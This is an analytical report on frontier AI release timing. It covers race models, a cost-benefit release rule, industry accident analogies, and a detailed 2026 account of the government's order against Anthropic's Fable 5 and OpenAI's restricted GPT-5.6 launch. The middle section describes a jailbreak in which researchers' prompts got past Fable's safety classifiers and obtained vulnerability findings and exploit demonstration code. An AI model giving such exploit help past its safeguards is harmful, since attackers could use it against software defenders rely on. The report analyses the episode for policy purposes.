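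More information can also make a race safer, depending on what firms learn. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can't start again once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how close their rivals are, which tempts them to cut safety. Here, firms learn that a rival has stopped, which makes it safer for them to stop too. But faster news can also do harm when the firms only partly trust each other, because each may wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

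In all these models a catastrophe hits every firm. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong and colleagues give every team a payoff of zero after a disaster. Gan makes a similar assumption, as do Fudenberg and Koh. By contrast, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which a failure wipes out the failing company's earnings but leaves its rival untouched. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses the same kind of game to compare companies that always develop safely with companies that never do. Unsafe development is the only equilibrium when its chance of losing everything is below 51.5 percent, and safe development is the only one when that chance is above 92.1 percent.

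The accidents of 2026 fall between these extremes. The companies survived them, and their rivals could study what had gone wrong. These models leave out three effects that a lab has to consider when choosing a release date. An accident at one company can teach another something about its own product. It can also lead officials to restrict a company that had no accident, and customers can leave the damaged company for a competitor while it recovers.

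### A rule for a single release

Suppose a lab has finished a model and can either release it now or wait w weeks to test it further and improve its safeguards. If it releases now, a serious accident has probability p and would cost the lab L, and a government restriction has probability q and would cost it R. Waiting lowers these probabilities to p′ and q′. Each week of delay costs c in lost sales and customers.

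Releasing now has an expected cost of pL + qR. Waiting has an expected cost of p′L + q′R + cw. Waiting therefore pays if

(p − p′)L + (q − q′)R > cw.

An example with invented numbers shows how a rival's accident can change the answer. Let L be 1000, R be 500 and c be 20, all in millions of dollars, and let the wait be six weeks.

| Situation | Fall in p | Fall in q | Waiting saves | Waiting costs | Decision |
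|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rival's accident | 5% to 2% | 4% to 2% | 30 + 10 = 40 | 6 × 20 = 120 | Release |
| After the accident | 10% to 4% | 30% to 10% | 60 + 100 = 160 | 6 × 20 = 120 | Wait |
| After the accident, with the rival's customers looking for a new supplier | 10% to 4% | 30% to 10% | 60 + 100 = 160 | 6 × 30 = 180 | Release |

Most of the extra saving from waiting after the accident comes from the change in how the government would respond. If the lab learned nothing new about its own model, so that p still fell from 5 to 2 percent, waiting would save 130 and the lab would still wait. If only the accident risk changed and officials were no stricter than before, waiting would save 70 and the lab would release. A delay after a rival's accident is therefore poor evidence that a lab has found a similar flaw in its own model.

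In the last row the lab releases, as it would have before the accident, so the prospect of winning the rival's customers only offsets the delay the accident would otherwise have caused. An accident can hasten a release only if the lab was planning to wait. A smaller lab with the original chances and a weekly cost of 6, for example, would wait, because waiting would save it 40 and cost 36. If a rival's accident raises the weekly cost to 10 and officials treat the problem as the rival's alone, waiting would cost 60, so the lab releases at once. Whether a rival's accident delays or hastens a release depends on which term changes most and how close the decision was beforehand.

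Danger justifies waiting only to the extent that waiting reduces it. If officials were equally likely to restrict the model whatever the lab did, q would stay at 30 percent and waiting six weeks would save only 60. An order over a specific, fixable fault therefore gives rivals more reason to delay than one they consider arbitrary.

A short delay can be worthwhile even when a long one is not. Suppose the lab in the last row could get half of the benefit in two weeks, perhaps by checking whether its model has the same weakness as the rival's. It would save 80 at a cost of 60. A limited preview is another compromise, since it brings in some customers while testing continues.

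The rule counts only the company's own losses. It includes harm to the public in L only to the extent that the harm leads to lawsuits or lost business, or weighs on the managers' consciences. The rest is left out, much like Gan's hazard externality. The weekly cost of waiting, c, also depends on other labs. If they all wait, c falls because customers have fewer new models to switch to.

Outsiders can't calculate any of this for a real release, because companies do not publish their estimates of p and q. Other industries have much longer records of accidents and failures, and researchers have measured how competitors fared afterward.

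### When a rival's trouble brings in customers

Financial economists distinguish between two effects of a company's trouble on its competitors. Contagion occurs when the trouble reveals a weakness that the whole industry shares. A competitive effect occurs when the trouble is specific to that company and its rivals can win its customers. In the release rule, contagion raises p and q, and a competitive effect raises c. The same event can have both effects, in which case a rival's share price reflects only their net effect.

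*Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* (Lang and Stulz, 1992) measured that balance using US data from 1970 to 1989. When a bankruptcy became public, the combined share value of the bankrupt firm's competitors, with larger companies given more weight, fell by 1 percent on average. The bankrupt firms' own shares fell by 21.7 percent, according to *Effects of advertising and R&D on spillovers from a rival’s bankruptcy* (2023).

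The average combines losses in some industries with gains in others. Competitors lost more where companies carried heavy debts or where their share prices usually moved together, but they gained in highly concentrated industries with little debt. Cheng and McDonald, in *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements*, similarly found that airlines' shares rose after a competitor's bankruptcy while railroads' shares fell. *Industry contagion in loan spreads* reports that companies pay more for loans around the time of a rival's bankruptcy, but that the increase is smaller in concentrated industries.

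Frontier AI is highly concentrated, with only three main companies, which favors a competitive effect. But the labs build their models in similar ways, and Anthropic's equipment rent works much like debt because it is hard to cut in a bad year. Both of these features favor contagion.

A bankruptcy also differs from an AI accident because a bankrupt firm may shrink or disappear, while a lab usually stays in business after an accident and may restore its product within weeks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The lab's rivals therefore have less time to win its customers and are less likely to keep them. A bankruptcy also seldom gives the government a safety reason to restrict healthy competitors, so it has no close equivalent to the jump in q that an accident can cause.

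In *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response*, Ball, Macher and Stern (2019) studied whether medical device makers bring out products sooner after a rival's recall, which share prices can't show. They began with Guidant, which recalled several of its best-selling implantable defibrillators in 2005 after patients died. Guidant did not submit another new defibrillator to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for six years, while its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, submitted new ones in rapid succession.

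To find out whether this was typical, they collected FDA records from 2003 to 2015, including 16,456 applications for devices similar to ones already on the market and 191 for major new devices. For each application, they counted the recalls by the company and by its competitors over the previous 24 months. They then estimated how those recalls affected the time between the company's applications, allowing for differences between companies, products and years.

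For the simpler devices, a one-standard-deviation increase in competitors' recalls brought a company's next application forward by 42.4 days, a large effect given the usual gap of about 160 days. An equivalent increase in a company's own recalls delayed its next application by 75 days. Companies with broad product ranges accounted for almost all of the response to competitors, and the response was largest in markets with few competitors. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic resemble those companies, since each sells several kinds of product in a market with few serious rivals.

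Still, the size of the effect is uncertain. A later version of the study, *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, puts the acceleration at more than two weeks and finds it only among publicly traded companies and companies with broad product ranges. In the 2019 sample, each company's competitors had on average about 345 recalls in two years, so the one-standard-deviation increase behind these figures represents many recalls over time rather than one dramatic event.

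Hurrying is also less dangerous for a device maker than for an AI lab. The FDA must clear or approve these devices before anyone can sell them, so a company that applies early still faces the same review. The later version found no evidence that how quickly companies applied after a recall predicted the quality of their later products. A US lab faces no such review, so the testing it cuts short may be the only testing its model gets. A recall also often concerns one manufacturer's defect, and competitors can be fairly confident that their own devices don't share it. When outsiders have found a way around a rival's safeguards, a lab has less reason to be confident that its own models don't share the weakness.

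### When an accident harms the whole industry

Competitors may lose overall from a recall even in industries where it creates an opening for them. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King review earlier research in which a drug company's recall lowered the combined value of 50 rivals' shares by 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company responsible. These results are compatible with the medical device findings, because a company can be worse off after a rival's failure and still have good reason to hurry while customers who want to switch are available.

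Barnett and King studied the chemical industry before and after its worst accident. On December 3, 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. They excluded the Bhopal leak because it was so extreme. They examined 92 smaller accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, each of which injured or killed someone, and tracked the shares of 735 companies with chemical operations for five days after each one.

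Before Bhopal, an accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent on average. In the five years after Bhopal, the average drop was about 1.1 percent, roughly what the company responsible for an accident lost on average over the whole period. Investors had apparently begun to treat a leak at one plant as news about all plants. Insurers did too, and some refused to cover chemical operations that posed no danger to the public.

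The losses to other companies almost disappeared after the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a safety and public outreach program, at the end of the 1980s. The program reduced the harm that accidents at member companies did to the rest of the industry, but it gave members no special protection from other companies' accidents. Barnett and King think the program worked by informing the public. They note that in other studies, members had not cut pollution faster than nonmembers.

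The estimate for the years before Bhopal is the weakest part of the comparison, because only about 4 percent of the observations come from that period. Memories of Bhopal could also have faded by the 1990s. Barnett and King tested for this and found no significant effect of elapsed time, although such an effect is hard to separate from the other changes they measured.

If the main result is right, the damage from an accident depends partly on what happened before it. An incident that would barely change q in a quiet year could change it a great deal after a disaster. A lab that judges its risk from how officials treated earlier accidents could therefore be badly wrong.

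The chemical companies differ from the AI labs in ways that affect both sides of the release rule. Few people could tell hundreds of chemical producers apart, so it was easy to blame them all. Officials and large customers know OpenAI, Anthropic and Google individually and can punish one without punishing the others. The chemical study also concerns the value of plants already operating, not the timing of new products. It would be hard to repeat for the AI incidents of July to September 2026, because Anthropic's shares began trading only in November and Alphabet's share price reflects many businesses besides Gemini.

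Nuclear power is the strongest example of companies that depended on one another's safety. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, US operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise standards across the industry. Barnett and King quote its founding chairman's explanation: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees gives a detailed history of the institute and judges the industry's self-regulation surprisingly successful.

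Rees's book is a case study with no comparison group, so it is hard to separate the effects of the institute's work from those of the government's. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* stresses that the accident also led to more regulations and stricter enforcement. Neither effort removed the danger. Lyman (2009) called the frequency of serious near misses alarming and cited the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where regulators let the operator postpone an inspection for leaks in 2002.

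R was enormous for the operators. Barnett and King observed in 2008 that regulators had not approved a new US nuclear plant since the accident. The operators also had almost no competitive reason to hurry. Most American households in 1979 had to buy electricity from the local utility, so an operator could not win many customers from the owner of Three Mile Island, however long that plant stayed shut. In the release rule, the accident raised p and q but left c nearly unchanged. The operators lost few sales by cooperating on safety, but an AI lab's customers can switch to a rival far more easily than those households could.

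## The June 2026 order against Anthropic and OpenAI's restricted launch

The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026 gave Anthropic's customers good reason to consider other suppliers. OpenAI's competing model, GPT-5.6, was almost ready, but Anthropic's Fable 5 was back on sale by the time everyone could buy GPT-5.6.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was the public version. It came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking or other dangerous work. When a request was blocked, the weaker Opus 4.8 could answer it. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with advanced safety safeguards*. Mythos 5 had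 fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defending important software.

A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government Fable's launch date several times and nobody had objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Government testers had also helped attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Several sources in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said officials had told Anthropic they would treat the release as the first test case for the president's June 2 order on voluntary access.

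Even before Fable appeared, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls, according to a Washington Post report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The administration had approved 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that the lab had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but the episode had damaged trust.

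On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that his researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. In Herrera and Nolan's account, he raised the finding on a call about something else, and White House officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites another source who said Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown.

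Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles discussed the problem with other officials on Friday morning. A White House official said the officials had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof". According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not describe the threat.

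Amodei joined three calls with senior officials that day and argued that the jailbreak was narrow, not universal. He asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to a longer copy of Cai and Haslett's report, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

The administration and Anthropic still disagree about whether the company refused to cooperate. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. The accounts could both be true if Anthropic was willing to fix the jailbreak but not to withdraw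 its best model within 90 minutes on evidence it had not seen.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline, three days after their launch.

### What the letter required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in the letter that it needed a license to give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company now needs an export license. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

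Lutnick's order applied only to foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, but Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking individual logins would not have been enough, because many customers build the models into software used by employees in several countries, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig described in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, so customers who lost access to its best product could still keep Anthropic as a supplier.

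Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to cover every foreign person in every country, although it thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for finding such a risk (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)).

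The main legal question was whether answering a prompt counts as an export. Fable users send and receive text but never get the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security advised that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the underlying technology stays where it is. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not clearly have that power already.

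Commerce could reply that a competitor can copy many of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Engineers can also, with difficulty, work backward from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreign national in the US as an export.

On June 18, House members asked Commerce whether it had followed the legally required process of interagency review and public notice (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. In July the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. He denied that the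 decision was based on a phone call and said the government had assessed the risk itself, according to S&P Global.

These doubts did little to help Anthropic in June. Defying the order meant risking prosecution, and a lawsuit could take longer than the model's commercial life. Anthropic complied in under five hours, taking a leading model off the market even though the order might not survive in court.

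### How serious the jailbreak was

Amazon's researchers had used prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

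Fable's classifiers normally blocked this work, even though weaker models could do it, because Anthropic had deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. This safety margin was larger than in any earlier Anthropic launch. In Anthropic's view, the jailbreak got one of these probably harmless requests past the classifiers but did not unlock the hacking abilities that made Mythos unusual.

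Several security experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, according to O'Brien. Stamos organized an open letter against the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The experts told Lutnick and Cairncross that the order had taken "the best models away from defenders", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

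Their agreement is strong evidence that this finding posed little danger, although Anthropic had given Moussouris the report and had run the comparison with weaker models itself. Officials also had to consider what a more skilled attacker might do with the same method or a better one. Anthropic had acknowledged that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It had also spent two months warning that Mythos was too dangerous for the public, so officials had reason to worry about any gap in the safeguards that kept Fable's users from Mythos's abilities. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher who thought the company had brought the order on itself by describing its product as "a munition in every press release".

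Anthropic's best argument was that a standard of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers" (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Many security experts believe that every current model is vulnerable to some form of jailbreak.

But officials did not apply that standard to GPT-5.5, which they left on sale although it could do the same work without a jailbreak. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The government was therefore concerned about a jailbreak of a model with Mythos-level abilities, and GPT-5.6 was the next model likely to have those abilities.

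### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. By Tuesday the talks had stalled and the controls were still in place. On June 18 Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal.

The models with the fewest safeguards returned first. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a group of trusted partners, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress", but he left the controls on Fable 5 in place. Releasing Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users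 more than any safeguard, because they could check a group of that size but not the hundreds of millions of people with access to Fable.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day and to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds soon after. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique Amazon had reported. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and these again went to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, the government's testers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and those in place when Commerce acted, and agreed that both were extremely strong.

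Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It would give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release.
- It would tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
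- It would work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic described these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is hard to tell which ones officials demanded in return for lifting the controls. Anthropic had already let the government test Fable before launch. Its promises of staff and computing power went beyond that, and a smaller developer might not have the money to match them.

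The company also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One of the scale's four criteria is how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. Amazon's finding would have scored low on that criterion, based on Anthropic's own tests.

Fable 5 was more restrictive when it returned. Some customers complained that it refused basic biology questions and more of their coding tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic extended subscribers' full access through July 12 and promised to reduce the false alarms. Mythos 5 was still available only to a small group of American organizations on July 9, according to Quartz, while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners.

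### OpenAI's restricted launch

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to government agencies for about a month before its launch, including during Altman's visit to Washington in early June, according to Newsquawk's *Trump Administration asks OpenAI to stagger release of new model*. Cairncross's office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

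On Wednesday, June 24, Altman told employees about the limited launch and said it was the best way to reach a wide release quickly, according to The Information. He also spoke that day to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI had already shared its limited-release plan with senior officials when Lutnick warned it not to proceed until more agencies agreed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. The two White House offices evidently could not speak for the whole administration.

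In a memo the next day, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI later described a milder process in which it shared names and officials gave feedback. The preview opened on June 26 to about 20 customers, some of whom used the model through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI expected the list to grow the following week.

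OpenAI objected publicly the same day, writing that it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" because the process kept the best tools from the users, businesses, security defenders and foreign partners who needed them. It accepted the limit as a short-term step and did not threaten to release the model without the government's agreement.

CAISI then tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. They stayed until the administration was satisfied, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. On the night of July 7, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public on July 9, and it did.

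Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). Differences between OpenAI's two safety reports on the model give some indication of what they were. In the introduction to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, OpenAI wrote that it was taking a more conservative approach. It said that the hacking safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and that users could easily retry a blocked request on a weaker model. None of this is in the introduction to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on June 26.

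If OpenAI made these changes during the preview, it adopted much the same solution as Anthropic, blocking more requests and letting a weaker model handle them. But OpenAI may already have had some of these safeguards in June, and it did not attribute them to the government.

### The two restrictions compared

| | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export license requirement, backed by criminal and civil penalties | None; the government made a request and OpenAI agreed |
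| Notice | 90 minutes by phone, according to Anthropic's source, then a letter with immediate effect | About a month of talks, though it is unclear when officials first asked for a limit |
| Stage of release | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Customers allowed | None at first; more than 100 organizations for Mythos 5 from June 26; general access to Fable 5 from July 1 | About 20 from June 26; general access from July 9 |
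| Days lost | About 18 for Fable 5; about 14 for the first Mythos 5 users and longer for others | 13 between the preview and general release, possibly not all because of the government |

OpenAI's delay is hard to calculate because the company never announced an earlier release date. The only earlier date available comes from a rumor that GPT-5.6 would come out on June 25, which Noles repeated with a warning in *GPT-5.6 Rumors*. That would make the delay 14 days. But OpenAI also said it was phasing the release because it was uncertain what such a capable model might do in combination with other tools. It planned two more weeks of testing by human experts before general release, according to Roytburg and Nolan. It might have waited for those results even if officials had asked for nothing. If the rumor was right, the government could therefore have caused anywhere from none of the delay to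 all two weeks of it.

A lost day probably did more harm to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Some of Anthropic's customers had built Fable 5 into their products and had to disable or reroute those connections overnight. OpenAI's customers were still using GPT-5.5 and only had to wait for a better model. The request also let OpenAI control its announcement, while Anthropic had to explain a sudden shutdown less than two weeks after filing confidentially for its stock market listing.

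OpenAI lost a competitive opportunity. If it had released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 25, Anthropic's best public model would have been unavailable for about the first six days. Instead, Fable 5 returned eight days before GPT-5.6 went on general sale. Under the release rule, the order against Anthropic should have raised OpenAI's weekly cost of waiting, because Anthropic's customers were looking for an alternative. OpenAI waited anyway, which suggests it considered the risk of defying the government greater than the sales it might win.

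### Whether the order caused OpenAI's restriction

The timing makes it plausible that the order against Anthropic affected OpenAI's launch. OpenAI's preview began exactly two weeks after the order, and many of the same officials dealt with both companies. On June 26, the two companies ended up with nearly the same arrangement, a list of trusted organizations that the government had approved. The Information described the limits on GPT-5.6 as part of a "new normal" after the administration's confrontation with Anthropic.

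The similar arrangement is limited evidence that the order against Anthropic led to OpenAI's restricted launch, because officials could have taken the idea from elsewhere. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, before Commerce had acted against anyone, and Trump's June 2 order provided for officials and developers to choose trusted partners for early access.

The main evidence for a common cause is a source who told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut down its models, and that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. By this account, the government would have treated any model that good at hacking the same way. OpenAI's own comparison of the model with Mythos Preview supports the claim about its capability. An official had also told Axios by June 13 that any model at or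 above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. That statement came well before OpenAI's restriction became public but after the order, so it doesn't show that the policy existed before June 12.

Both OpenAI and the administration had reason to present the restriction as routine, and the source's connection to them is unknown. The early talks are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Anthropic had held similar talks and let the government test Fable 5, yet by its account nobody asked it to limit the launch. On June 9 a company could release a model with Mythos-level abilities and strong safeguards to the public, but two weeks later OpenAI could not do so without a preview. Hacking ability alone can't explain that change, because Fable 5 already had the same underlying abilities.

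Officials must have become more cautious in between, and the order against Anthropic is only one possible reason. Amazon's report may have persuaded them that no lab's safeguards were reliable enough for a model of this kind, especially since Jassy had told Bessent he was worried about every lab. If so, the report caused both restrictions, and officials would have limited GPT-5.6 even if Anthropic had withdrawn Fable voluntarily and Lutnick had never sent his letter. The Decoder suggested another possible cause of both, the June 2 executive order, which agencies were still working out how to apply.

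The restriction also covered OpenAI's two smaller models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as comparable to GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, and Luna as its cheapest option. If Mythos-like ability was the only concern, there was little reason to hold back either model. OpenAI may have wanted to launch all three models together. But if officials asked for the restriction on all three, they were more cautious than the explanation given to Axios required.

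The order probably mattered more to OpenAI's decision to agree. The request had no legal force, but Lutnick had threatened Anthropic with prosecution over a similar model twelve days before he told Altman to get more agencies' approval. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. OpenAI might have cooperated without that example, since it had already done so for weeks, but it would have been in a stronger position to refuse or bargain.

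The most likely explanation combines the two. Officials probably wanted to limit GPT-5.6 because of its hacking ability and the doubts Amazon had raised about safeguards. The order against Anthropic meant that officials only had to ask OpenAI, and it may have led Commerce to insist on approval from more agencies. If so, the order mainly affected how strict the restriction was and how readily OpenAI accepted it. The evidence for separating the causes this way is circumstantial.

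OpenAI's launch plan as of June 11 would be the best piece of evidence. If the company had already planned a preview limited to customers the government approved, the order changed little. If it had planned a general release, something after that date changed the plan. Messages from the two White House offices would help date the request to limit GPT-5.6. If the request was made before June 11, neither Amazon's report nor the order could have been its original cause.

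The effect of Amazon's report would be harder to separate from that of the order, because the two came only a day apart. Records of the talks could show whether officials asked OpenAI about the weakness Amazon had found or warned it about export controls. Notes from OpenAI's internal discussions could show whether executives expected a similar letter if they refused. Later launches are a weaker test, because by then every company had seen what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June and could have restricted its own models in advance.

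### What Google gained and risked

Google had no new flagship to sell while Fable 5 was offline, because Gemini 3.5 Pro was late. Anthropic's customers could fall back on Opus 4.8 or move to GPT-5.5, and both ranked above Google's best generally available model. Google could still hope to win buyers who wanted a second supplier in case the government acted again, but few customers had reason to choose Gemini for its performance.

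The order also hurt Google, whose cloud service sells Anthropic's models. The service lost Fable 5 as a product and got it back slightly later than Anthropic's own platforms did. The order put Anthropic's coming stock market listing at risk too, and Google had an interest in that listing as a shareholder.

Google benefited from having no model under review while officials were improvising the process, because it could see what they asked of Anthropic and OpenAI before it had to submit a flagship model of its own. It was also helping Anthropic draft the severity scale for jailbreaks, which gave it a say in a standard that officials might later apply to Gemini. However, Google lacked OpenAI's experience with the process, which Altman expected to make his company's next review "much smoother."

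Google's main risk was that its next flagship would be good enough at hacking to face the same treatment. The Gemini models it already sold were below the threshold the official had described to Axios, but a model strong enough to compete with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 might well be above it. Google would then have to fit a government review into a schedule that was already late.

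## What the other companies learned to expect from the government

In the summer of 2026, no published rule specified when the government would restrict a new model, so OpenAI and Google had to learn what to expect from the latest case. The June order against Anthropic suggested that officials cared about hacking ability, might give 90 minutes' notice and could force a model off the market. The GPT-5.6 launch two weeks later suggested the same concern but a milder process, with about a month of talks and a short list of approved customers.

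Anthropic had involved officials before launching Fable 5 and still lost it three days after release, so rivals could not be sure that doing the same would protect their own releases. In the release rule, a rival therefore had to guess both q, the probability of a restriction, and how much waiting would lower it.

A company also had to guess which officials would prevail, because even if it understood the last case correctly, it could be wrong about the next one if different officials won. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cited a Politico report that described three camps in the administration. David Sacks's camp put innovation first, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's camp wanted tighter limits on models such as Mythos. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favored a voluntary first look at new models.

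### Testing agreements

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their testing agreements with CAISI in May, before these events. CAISI also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. The agreements are voluntary, and NIST did not announce any requirement that companies delay a model's release until CAISI finishes testing it.

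The government used this kind of testing on later releases. Its testers examined Fable 5 before launch, and CAISI tested GPT-5.6 between the preview and general release. But CAISI and the bureau that enforces export controls both belong to the Commerce Department. The department shut down Anthropic's models despite having a testing agreement with the company, so rivals had little reason to think a similar agreement would protect them.

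CAISI's place in the new system was also unclear. Axios reported that it had no role in Trump's June 2 order and that a Commerce spokesperson declined to answer questions about this. The NSA instead uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered". CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump told agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Its job, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements and lead unclassified evaluations. A company cannot tell from a good result in those evaluations whether its model is above the NSA's threshold.

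### The June 2 order

The order could have been much stricter. Tom's Hardware reported that officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the plan, which an early, unsigned draft would have made mandatory. The Miami Herald cited a May report by Politico that companies might need a government "green light" before releasing advanced models. According to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), the final version made participation voluntary and cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

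That cut matters a great deal at the current pace of releases. Judging by the past year's launches, a lab can expect its two main rivals together to release about one new flagship in 30 days and about three in 90. But a review may delay a launch by less than its full length, because the company can do its own testing at the same time.

Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, wrote in the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), that companies still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory. He called the order a minor win for technology companies but thought it otherwise much the same as earlier drafts.

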